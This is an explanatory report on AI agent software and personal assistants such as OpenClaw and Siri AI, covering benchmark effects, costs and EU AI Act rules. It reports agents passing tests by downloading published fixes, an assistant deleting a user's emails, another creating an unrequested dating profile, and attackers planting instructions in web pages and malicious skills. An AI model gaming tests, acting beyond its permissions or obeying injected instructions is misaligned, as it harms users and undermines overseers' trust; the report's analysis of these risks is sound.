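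The prompt grows with every step, but a model can read only a limited amount at once, so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Some other agent programs also save notes for later sessions. Codex gives the model a planning tool for writing and updating a task list. Many agent programs can start helper agents, which are separate runs of the model with their own instructions and an empty history. A helper does one part of the job, such as testing, and reports back.

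Permissions determine which folders the agent can change, whether it can use the internet and when it must ask the user first. In Codex, the restrictions on files and network access apply only to its own command tool. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

Agent software can be very small. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven systems. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool for running commands, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. Their reported bug-fixing results are in a similar range, though they come from different models and different times. Much of the extra code in larger systems handles safety, error recovery, cost and convenience. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that 13 open-source coding agents were built largely by combining a few basic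 loops.

### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop adds tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The work might go like this:

| What the model produces | What the wraparound does |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Sends the instructions, tool list, permissions and request |
| A request to search the shop's code for "tax" | Runs the search and returns the matches |
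| A short plan and a request for two files | Saves the plan and returns the files |
| A new test that should expose the fault | Saves and runs the test, then returns the error message |
| A change to three lines of code | Checks that the agent may edit this file, then makes the change |
| A request to run all the shop's tests | Runs them and reports that one now fails |
| A correction and a request to run the tests again | Runs them and reports that all pass |
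| A summary for the programmer | Shows the summary and stops, because there is no further tool request |

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* says that the model does the reasoning at each step and the agent software, or harness, handles the rest. In this example, the model finds the cause and writes the correction, while the harness lets it read the code and learn from a failed attempt. A better harness might find the right file sooner or insist on a final test, but it could not help much if the model did not understand the code.

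### The estimates from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such improvements on one scale. They reviewed published results for tools, prompts, agent software, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning. For each, they estimated how much more training computation an unimproved model would have needed to do as well:

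compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would give the same score without the improvement. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20.

Their best-measured agent was LATS, which tries several approaches to a problem, tests them and continues with the most promising. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's results by more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

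Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, because they relied on other researchers' experiments and inventors tend to report the tests on which their methods do well. The measure has no meaning for many agents, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code however much training it has had. They thought comparing agents with each other would be more useful, but there was little data for that in 2023.

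### One model under several wraparounds

By 2026 many researchers had compared how the same model performed with different agent software, and some differences looked large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on a test of command-line work with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's own Codex.

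Some of these differences may have other causes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that most comparisons run each combination only once, although scores for an unchanged agent have differed by up to 6 points between runs. A poor connection between the harness and the test can affect scores much more. The paper cites *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

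Liu and Han ran seven models under Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a popular open-source system, OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard repair tasks, changing the agent software altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as running the same agent again. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%. No agent software was consistently best.

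Two other studies used different tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three wraparounds on 50 command-line tasks. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models under seven wraparounds on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. The table gives examples from all three studies:

| Study | Model | Lowest and highest score | Difference in cost |
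|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 and 38 of 45 tasks | $0.39 to $0.42 per attempt |
| Liu and Han | GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 22 of 45 tasks | 3 to 4 times |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | 38% and 46% | About 40 times as many tokens per solved task |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 and 73.1 points | About 3 times between the lowest and highest scorers |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 and 65.1 points | No price, because the model ran locally |

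The fortyfold difference in tokens may be partly an accounting effect, since the wraparounds count tokens differently. Still, cost generally varies more between wraparounds than success does. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models under three wraparounds on 642 tasks. The choice of wraparound explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under one wraparound as under another. Spending more does not guarantee better work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest under a wraparound that cost three times as much to run as the one under which it scored highest.

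The large exceptions come from particular pairings of agent software and model. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two agent programs with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of repair tasks, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached its maximum length. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. But OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks.

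All these studies compare one working agent with another, so they cannot measure the much bigger step from a model that can only answer to one that can also act. Even 100 lines of code can be enough for that step, and everyone has such code. A company can usually gain only a few more points from more elaborate software, plus a lower bill if it chooses well.

### Which parts help, and whether the gains last

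Agent software loses its advantage if a new model can do by itself what an earlier model needed the software to do. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in public results for SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repair. The open-source wraparound OpenHands scored 13.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points more with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. Two other wraparounds also lost part of their lead.

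Hu and colleagues' own experiments on 300 repair tasks showed a less regular pattern. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points to 2.7 as Qwen models improved. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and almost zero for the strongest. This may be because weak models can't use complicated software and strong ones don't need it. Hu and colleagues also suspect that developers have trained newer models specifically for this kind of task.

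The pattern reversed when agents had to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. On this task, only the newest models consistently gained from the more complex agent software. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 52.3% with Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 45.1% to 52.8%. Newer models may therefore need less help from agent software on familiar tasks but benefit from better software on harder ones.

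Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and measured the change in score on the same kind of task:

| Added part | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Shortening the history | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |
| All parts together | +7.4 points | +6.2 points |

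Planning and written guides to common procedures helped a little. General-purpose helpers, such as those for design and coding, made the results worse. Shortening the history more than halved the text the models had to read, but probably also removed details they needed later.

The specialised helpers worked mainly by improving how the agent explored. In one task, mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. The researchers' full agent software ran it only 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. In another task, mini-SWE-agent stopped after three trials, while the full software made 45 and did better. With both models, the full software came within about 2 points of Claude Code, so a small academic team could reproduce most of the advantage that a leading laboratory's product provides.

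### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Agent software can also use more inference compute on a problem, most simply by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that some providers let customers set the amount of effort. Two tests of the same model may therefore have used different settings. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI says that reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them.

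Another way is to try several times. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 70% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts can solve the problem 83% of the time if it gets five attempts and something can recognise a correct solution. If it stops at the first success, it needs about 2.8 attempts on average. Without a checker, picking one of the five answers at random is right only 30% of the time.

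Repeated attempts help less when the checker makes even occasional mistakes. Suppose it always accepts a correct solution but also accepts one wrong solution in ten, and the agent submits the first solution that passes. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of producing a correct solution that passes and a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that does. Over five attempts, the agent submits a correct solution 73% of the time and a wrong one 17% of the time, and nothing passes the other 10% of the time.

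Real attempts also tend to fail on the same problems. If an agent solves 30% of a set of tasks in each run, two independent runs should together solve 51%. But Liu and Han found that the outcome changed from one run to the next on a median of only 13% of their hard tasks. At that rate, two runs would together solve only 36.5% (30% plus half of 13%). More attempts do little for tasks beyond the model's ability.

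Checking is often the weakest part. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites research showing that models often fail to verify their own work and don't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. In Vats and Golev's experiment, one of the three wraparounds accepted a plausible but wrong solution as final in 14 of 100 attempts, while the other two never did. In one Harness-Bench task, an agent overlooked a valid attachment, recorded it as missing and sent the person an unnecessary reminder. Its final check covered only the files it had saved, so it missed the mistake.

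An agent can also pass a test without solving the problem. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published correction from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

Repeated attempts are most useful where success is easy to recognise and failure has few consequences. Cyberattacks on a copy of the target's software fit well, because it is clear whether an attack got in. Biological work fits much less well, since testing a result may take weeks in a laboratory. An agent also cannot simply retry an email or a bank transfer once it has gone through. The same agent software might therefore add a great deal to one dangerous ability while adding almost nothing to another.

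### The falling price of a given score

Repeated attempts also get cheaper as the cost of running a model falls. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gave a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and Cottier's estimates for different scores range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test and the level of performance.

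If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 13 each year, five attempts cost as much as one attempt did seven and a half months earlier (ln 5 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.63 years), and a hundred attempts cost as much as one did about 21 months earlier. If the price falls by a factor of 5 each year, a hundred attempts cost as much as one did almost three years earlier.

These estimates describe the price of a score that some model has already reached. They do not mean that the newest model gets 13 times cheaper each year. A company that always wants the best available model may spend more every year, especially if its agents reason for longer.

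A company that could never pay for a frontier training run can already easily pay for many attempts at a single problem with a frontier model. At the cost Liu and Han measured, a hundred attempts at a difficult bug with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $40. The world's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI estimates, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Untested abilities or borrowed ones

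Davidson and colleagues worried that cheap improvements would let a much wider range of people extend what frontier models can do, in ways the original developer had not anticipated. One of their examples was an agent that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. It searched for information, planned experiments and synthesised several substances. A software-repair benchmark cannot measure how much such a tool adds, because the model could not do the work at all without it.

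They recommended testing models with the best improvements available and treating the result as a minimum. They also recommended that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The comparisons from 2026 support both suggestions. An evaluator who tested Qwen3.8-27B only with the wraparound Goose would have given it 25.9 points and missed that a free alternative could get 65.1 from the same model. Testing with several wraparounds would be an inexpensive way to avoid this.

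For ordinary coding and office work, though, there is more evidence that builders get most of their agents' capability from the model. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 of the 45 hard tasks with every agent program. None of the other six models solved more than 27 with any of the programs, so clever software did not turn a weaker model into a frontier one. Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores generally varied less between agent programs. A company with a frontier model needed little clever software to get most of the model's ability.

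The laboratories' own agent software has only a small advantage over open-source systems. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code led the two open-source systems by about 2 points on the larger set of repair tasks and had no lead on the hard ones. With the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Hu and colleagues used to write whole programs, Claude Code beat OpenCode by less than a point. Good designs also spread quickly. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, and Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had copied parts of Claude Code's design. The laboratories' main advantage is that they own the models and can train them to work with particular tools.

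A builder that rents a closed model depends on its owner, who can raise the price, change the model or end the contract. *Harness or Model?* (2026) notes that using a provider's own agent software ties the product to that provider. Neutral software makes it easier to switch, and even Codex can connect to other companies' models with a compatible interface. But switching can reduce performance. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one piece of agent software lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another. A builder can avoid some of this dependence by downloading an open-weight model, but it will be several months behind the frontier.

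Agent software is therefore likely to let many more companies use near-frontier capability than produce it. The serious exceptions are specialised tools that allow a model to do something new, and tasks whose results can be reliably checked, where a company can pay for more attempts. In both cases the model's provider may know less about the finished agent than its builder does. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen such information gaps between companies.

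## Personal assistants and the risks of wide use

A personal assistant is an agent that works in its user's accounts, where it may read mail, reply to a friend, book a table or pay a bill. Even if an assistant adds little to what its model can do, it can increase the harm the model does, because it gives the model access to many people's private lives at once.

### Many users and one flaw

Suppose a million people use the same assistant, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting its user's mail on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about 100 people lose their mail each day, and the number rarely exceeds 130. Support staff can help them while engineers look for the fault.

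Now suppose that all the copies share one fault, which some outside event sets off on one day in 10,000. The average is still 100 losses a day, but the losses now come about once every 27 years, when a million people lose their mail on the same day.

This second pattern is called correlated failure. Spreading the users over ten assistants helps only if the ten do not share the faulty part. A fault in one assistant's latest update affects 100,000 people, but a fault in a model that all ten use affects the full million. Assistants can also share agent software or add-ons, or read the same web page. An attacker can hide instructions in such a page, and a model may treat them as instructions from its user.

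Assistants can also cause trouble collectively when none of them is malfunctioning. If a rumour about a bank leads 200,000 customers' assistants to move the customers' savings on the same morning, each assistant may be doing what its owner wanted. Customers moving the money themselves would take longer, and some would change their minds.

The harm from a failure depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can only read a calendar may give a wrong answer, while one that can spend money may empty an account. Makers cannot remove the access and keep the product useful because, as Sullivan (2026) explains in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, an assistant that runs errands across apps needs deep access to personal data.

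### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under an earlier name. It is a free, open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Users can choose a rented model, such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight one.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and wrote on his blog, steipete, that he next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use". A non-profit foundation now looks after OpenClaw, but he still makes the main technical decisions and OpenAI is one of its largest donors. OpenClaw therefore has close ties to a leading model developer, even though it works with any company's model.

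Nobody has published a reliable number of users. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation mentions "4.5 million new claws being born every week", where a claw is one copy of the assistant. That would be 234 million a year, so many claws are probably short-lived or belong to people who already have one. The software also reaches people through other products, such as Scout, an assistant for businesses that Microsoft built on OpenClaw's technology.

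A typical OpenClaw installation lets the agent run commands, read and change files and use the internet by default, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a paper on attacks that could spread across many assistants. Users can add "skills", packages of instructions and tools, from ClawHub, a marketplace that had more than 56,000 of them. Other assistants, including ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, also take skills directly from ClawHub, so one bad skill could affect users of several products. ZeroClaw reduces the danger by restricting which commands can use the network, and NanoClaw runs its agent in an isolated container.

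Anyone can upload a skill. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of ways to test agents for weaknesses, notes that the second most downloaded skill lets an agent find and add more skills by itself. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that skills run with the same privileges as the user, and that OpenClaw installed them without checking a digital signature. An agent might therefore install code that can access the user's files without the user seeing or approving it.

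Several things have already gone wrong:

- In February 2026, Business Insider reported that OpenClaw had deleted emails belonging to a director of AI alignment at Meta. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists this report, along with one by the security company Snyk on more than 280 skills that exposed access keys and personal data.
- The same month, a computer science student discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. He had told it to explore what it could do, but had not asked for a profile.
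- In June, criminals were using ClawHub to distribute malicious skills, two of which stole data from Macs, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

The foundation can repair OpenClaw's own code. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Developers fixed all those that needed action. The audit showed that the software must keep checking permissions during a long task, so that an agent loses access as soon as its user withdraws it. The fixes protect only people who install the new version. Because the licence lets anyone copy and change the code, the foundation cannot force other projects to adopt them.

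### Siri AI

Apple controls its new assistant, Siri AI, much more tightly. The company released it on 14 September 2026, at first as a beta for devices set to English. It works on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, and on many iPads and Macs. Apple has not said how many people use it.

Apple supplies the smaller models that run on the device. For harder requests, Siri AI uses a custom version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Apple licenses for roughly $1 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over*. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Apple can run this model on its own servers. Google trained the model, but Apple operates it and decides what it can do on a phone.

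Siri AI can search a user's messages, mail and photos, see what is on the screen, draft emails and share pictures. In the United States it can also help split a bill through Apple's payment service. Apple (2026) promises that its servers do not store users' personal data and that nobody, including Apple, can access it. That protects privacy, but it may make it harder for Apple to notice when thousands of assistants make the same mistake.

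In its first weeks, Siri AI does not seem to have caused any publicly reported incident like those involving OpenClaw. This is weak evidence of safety, since the assistant is new and can do less on its own. Apple has deliberately held back some features. John Ternus of Apple said the company wants to give the assistant more agentic tools, but only once it is sure that users understand the risks, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026). In its annual report, filed the same week, Apple warned investors that AI agents may act in unintended or unpredictable ways, as 新浪网 reported in *苹果警告AI智能体风险，未来将谨慎拓展Siri功能* (2026).

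Most of Siri AI's potential users in the EU do not have it yet, because it works there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital platforms. Apple argues that regulators would make it give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. It offered to introduce the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between those assistants and the phone, over 18 months, but says the European Commission refused.

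The Commission blames Apple for the delay, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). In *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, van Genabith (2026) agrees with Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple is using the delay to pressure Brussels. In October, Gurman thought five more months was the best case. Apple benefits from keeping rivals out, so its warnings are not impartial, but the OpenClaw incidents show that the danger is real. If the EU opens the iPhone to other assistants, many more companies could offer one with deep access, without training a model.

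### The Joint Research Centre's method

Reach is one of the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a proposal by four outside experts for measuring it. The proposal, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a particular general-purpose model. This includes people who ask a chatbot a question but excludes those who only read an article it wrote, because counting them would put every internet user within reach of every major model.

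Companies that offer a model to users would send the Commission a report each month. For each model, the report would give:

- the number of registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- the number of internet addresses that did so without registering
- the number of customers who did so through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model

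The Commission would add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it, counting only use in the EU. Röttger and colleagues suggest two thresholds. A company would have to report only if it served enough users, probably thousands. They expect this to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards its systemic risk only above a much higher threshold, probably millions of users. To choose sensible numbers, the Commission could collect reports for several months before setting either threshold.

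They reject easier measures such as downloads and GitHub stars, which reflect popularity but not a model's number of monthly users. Surveys would not work well either, because people often don't know which model is inside a product. Apple's announcement of Siri AI, for example, never mentioned Google.

Passing the trigger would not be enough to classify a model. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Commission should extend the regime to weaker models that are widely used. Extending it would burden more companies and could distract regulators from the most dangerous models. They also do not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these monthly reports.

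### Five groups of users, one model

Suppose five groups of people in the EU use the same open-weight model. Companies with at least 5,000 users must report, and the trigger is 1.5 million.

| How people use the model | Monthly users | Users reported |
|---|---|---|
| An office assistant | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| A shopping assistant | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| An open-source assistant, through users' own API accounts | 300,000 | 300,000 |
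| 100 small assistants with 4,000 users each | 400,000 | 100 |
| Assistants running entirely on users' own computers | 200,000 | 0 |
| Total | 2,400,000 | 1,800,100 |

No assistant reaches 1.5 million by itself, but together they take the model past the trigger. The makers of the small assistants do not have to report, and the company that hosts the model for them sees only 100 API customers, one for each maker.

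The reported total can also be too high. If 400,000 people use both the office assistant and the shopping assistant, the Commission counts them twice. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect, but it could matter more for personal assistants, because people may well use one at work and another at home.

A model's reach can also change overnight without any change to the model. If the maker of the shopping assistant switches to another model, the reported total falls to about 1.2 million, below the trigger. The total also depends on what counts as one model. Röttger and colleagues give a dated release of GPT-4o as an example of a model, while the Commission counts all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. Users of Apple's custom Gemini might therefore count towards another Gemini model's reach if Google built both from the same run.

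Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because they expect such users to be too few to matter. They wrote before OpenClaw existed. Nvidia now offers a version, NemoClaw, that installs OpenClaw and the company's open Nemotron models with a single command. If millions of people used assistants this way, the method would not count any of them.

The method also ignores what users allow a model to do, so someone who asks for a few recipes counts as much as someone who lets an assistant spend their money. That made sense for the proposal's main concern, that a widely used chatbot with a political or cultural bias could gradually shift what a whole society believes. Röttger and colleagues think this harm is almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. An assistant that acts for its users could suddenly harm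 many people at once, so their judgement about chatbots may understate the risk from assistants.

### Whether assistant makers are new systemic-risk actors

The best reason to treat assistant makers as a separate source of risk is that they make decisions the model's developer does not. They decide whether an assistant asks before paying, which accounts it can open and whether it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do less damage. Two assistants that use the same model could therefore pose very different risks. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, still did not turn its sandbox on automatically, while Apple is holding features back.

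A large maker can also change the risk for many people in one day. Apple can use a software update to give Siri AI a new power on every supported device without a new model. An assistant with access to millions of inboxes is also an attractive target for criminals, even if its model is far from the frontier.

The harm documented so far, however, has been local. The OpenClaw user lost emails and the student got an unwanted dating profile, but neither incident spread to other users. The malicious skills could hurt more people, but they worked much like ordinary malware. Banking apps and operating systems can also fail for millions of people at once, and nobody classes them as systemic-risk AI.

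The Act's definition is another obstacle because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A failure that any ordinary model could cause may therefore not qualify, however many people it affects. Röttger and colleagues think the Commission can still take reach into account, partly because a recital in the Act treats a significant impact on the EU market through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot override the definition. Even on their reading, the Commission would classify the model, not the assistant, so a popular assistant could bring its model's provider under the systemic-risk rules without its own maker being counted as a provider of such a model.

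Model providers may also be able to restrain assistants by cutting off access. This is easiest when many assistants rent models from a few companies. The table shows who could act in different cases:

| Problem | OpenClaw | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the model | The model's developer, or a user who switches models | Google and Apple |
| A fault in the assistant | The foundation, if users install the update | Apple |
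| A harmful skill or app | ClawHub, or a user who removes it | Apple or the app's developer |
| An emergency that requires a shutdown | The companies hosting the models, or each user | Apple |

Google could end its contract with Apple or stop supplying new versions, but the copy of its model on Apple's servers would presumably keep running until Apple turned it off. OpenClaw users have their own accounts with model providers, so a provider would first have to work out which requests came from OpenClaw. Blocked users could then switch to another company's model. A shutdown would work quickly only if several providers acted together.

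Cutting off access can itself cause a correlated failure. If a million people rely on an assistant to pay bills and answer urgent messages, stopping it without warning could do more damage than the original fault. A provider might do better to block only payments or require the user's approval before each action, but either would require the assistant maker's help.

None of this works for assistants that run on downloaded open-weight models, because the developer cannot take back the copies. The foundation can publish a safer version of OpenClaw, but each user decides whether to install it. Restraining these assistants depends on the choices of millions of users, and on the banks, mail services and other companies that can refuse an agent access to an account.

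## Who is responsible when an agent's builder did not train its model

Many agents combine one company's model with another company's software. The AI Act treats the model and the finished agent separately, each with its own provider and duties. The agent's builder takes on a model provider's duties only in special cases, mainly when it retrains the model on a very large scale.

### The one-third rule

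The Act leaves open how much a company must change somebody else's model before it becomes the provider of a new one. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, it added that a company normally becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

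The Commission expects a change on this scale to involve a lot of new data and to alter the model enough that regulators and customers need new documentation. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission also thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the change will affect the risks. It chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more computation with a large model than with a small one. A fixed limit might have covered a company that modified a large model but missed one that used the same data to modify a small model.

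Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, enough for the law to presume that it poses a systemic risk. A third of that is 10^25 FLOP. The costs below use the rental price given earlier, about $15 million for 10^25 FLOP.

| What the second company does | Added training | Share of the original | Cost | Provider of a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model for legal work | 10^23 FLOP | 0.3% | $150,000 | No |
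| Retrains it on a large scale | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | $18 million | Yes |
| Builds an agent around it | None | 0% | No training cost | No |

The company that retrains the model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, because the law presumes that the new model is as capable as the old one. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. The guidelines don't limit its systemic-risk duties in this way, although the code's chairs had wanted companies that modify models to be responsible only for their changes.

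When a company fine-tunes a closed model through the owner's online service, it can be unclear which of them modified the model, because the owner keeps control of the parameters. The Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding.

### When nobody knows the original figure

A modifier that cannot be expected to know how much computation it took to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (threshold 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (threshold 10^23).

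The fallback leads to the same results in the three cases above, but not for a retraining that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only a sixth of the compute used to train the original model, so a company that knew the original figure would not become a provider. If the company did not know the figure because the developer had kept it secret, it would exceed the fallback limit and take on the full duties of a systemic-risk provider.

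The difference can be much larger for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is nearly 60 times the fallback limit. But anyone who knows how many parameters an open-weight model uses and how many tokens it was trained on can roughly estimate its training compute and avoid the fallback.

A model that two companies train in turn can also cross the systemic-risk threshold without either company becoming responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but neither company would normally have systemic-risk duties, because the first stopped below the threshold and the second increased the training compute by only 22%.

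### A measure of effort

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) notes that critics have called the one-third rule both too broad and too narrow. A company might use a third of the original computation to teach a model Finnish without making it more dangerous, while another might remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that. In the second case, the Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, because the one-third figure is only a guide. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could choose different criteria.

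According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" if they change little. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at first, but more to reach it as companies used more computation. Ten months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, which may have far exceeded that threshold.

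The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, describes the same 10^23 FLOP test and the same deadlines as the 2025 text, although it dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The July date is probably a misprint for 18 July 2025, and the April date may refer to translations, since the Commission now offers the guidelines in all 24 official EU languages.

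### What the builder of an agent must do

A company that writes agent software around an unchanged model is normally the provider of an AI system. The European Commission says that agents are not a separate legal category and that an agent is typically a system containing at least one general-purpose model. The builder's duties depend mainly on what the agent is for.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, divides systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices outright, including harmful manipulation. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, and requires some other systems to be open about being AI. The rest have no special duties. Nannini and colleagues sort common kinds of agent by what they do, and these are some of their examples:

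| What the agent does | Level under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High risk |
| Decides how creditworthy somebody is | High risk |
| Suggests diagnoses from patients' records | High risk, if it counts as a medical device |
| Answers customers and issues refunds | Transparency |
| Writes, tests and releases code | Transparency |
| Manages a person's email and calendar | Transparency |

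Every row could involve the same model and nearly the same software. Other laws also apply, most importantly the EU's data protection law, because most of these agents handle personal data.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, design it so that people can oversee it, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. But the 2026 amendments postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a company that sells a hiring agent will therefore have few duties under the AI Act beyond those of a company that sells a calendar assistant.

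The transparency rules have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's final guidelines on these rules include special instructions for agents. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If its builder is unsure whether it will deal with people, the agent must disclose this by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely. For example, an assistant that writes to a restaurant to book a table would have to say that it is an AI and identify its user.

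### General-purpose agents and changed uses

The same personal assistant might sort holiday photos and rank job applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

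Nannini and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms. The company can forbid high-risk uses by contract and block them technically, which makes the product less useful. Or it can design the product for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply, which makes it more expensive. If it does neither, a single customer using the agent for hiring could make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

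A customer that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid having to give this help by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Many companies will have good reason to do that, and their customers would then have to meet the requirements without the help.

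### Becoming a model's provider without training it

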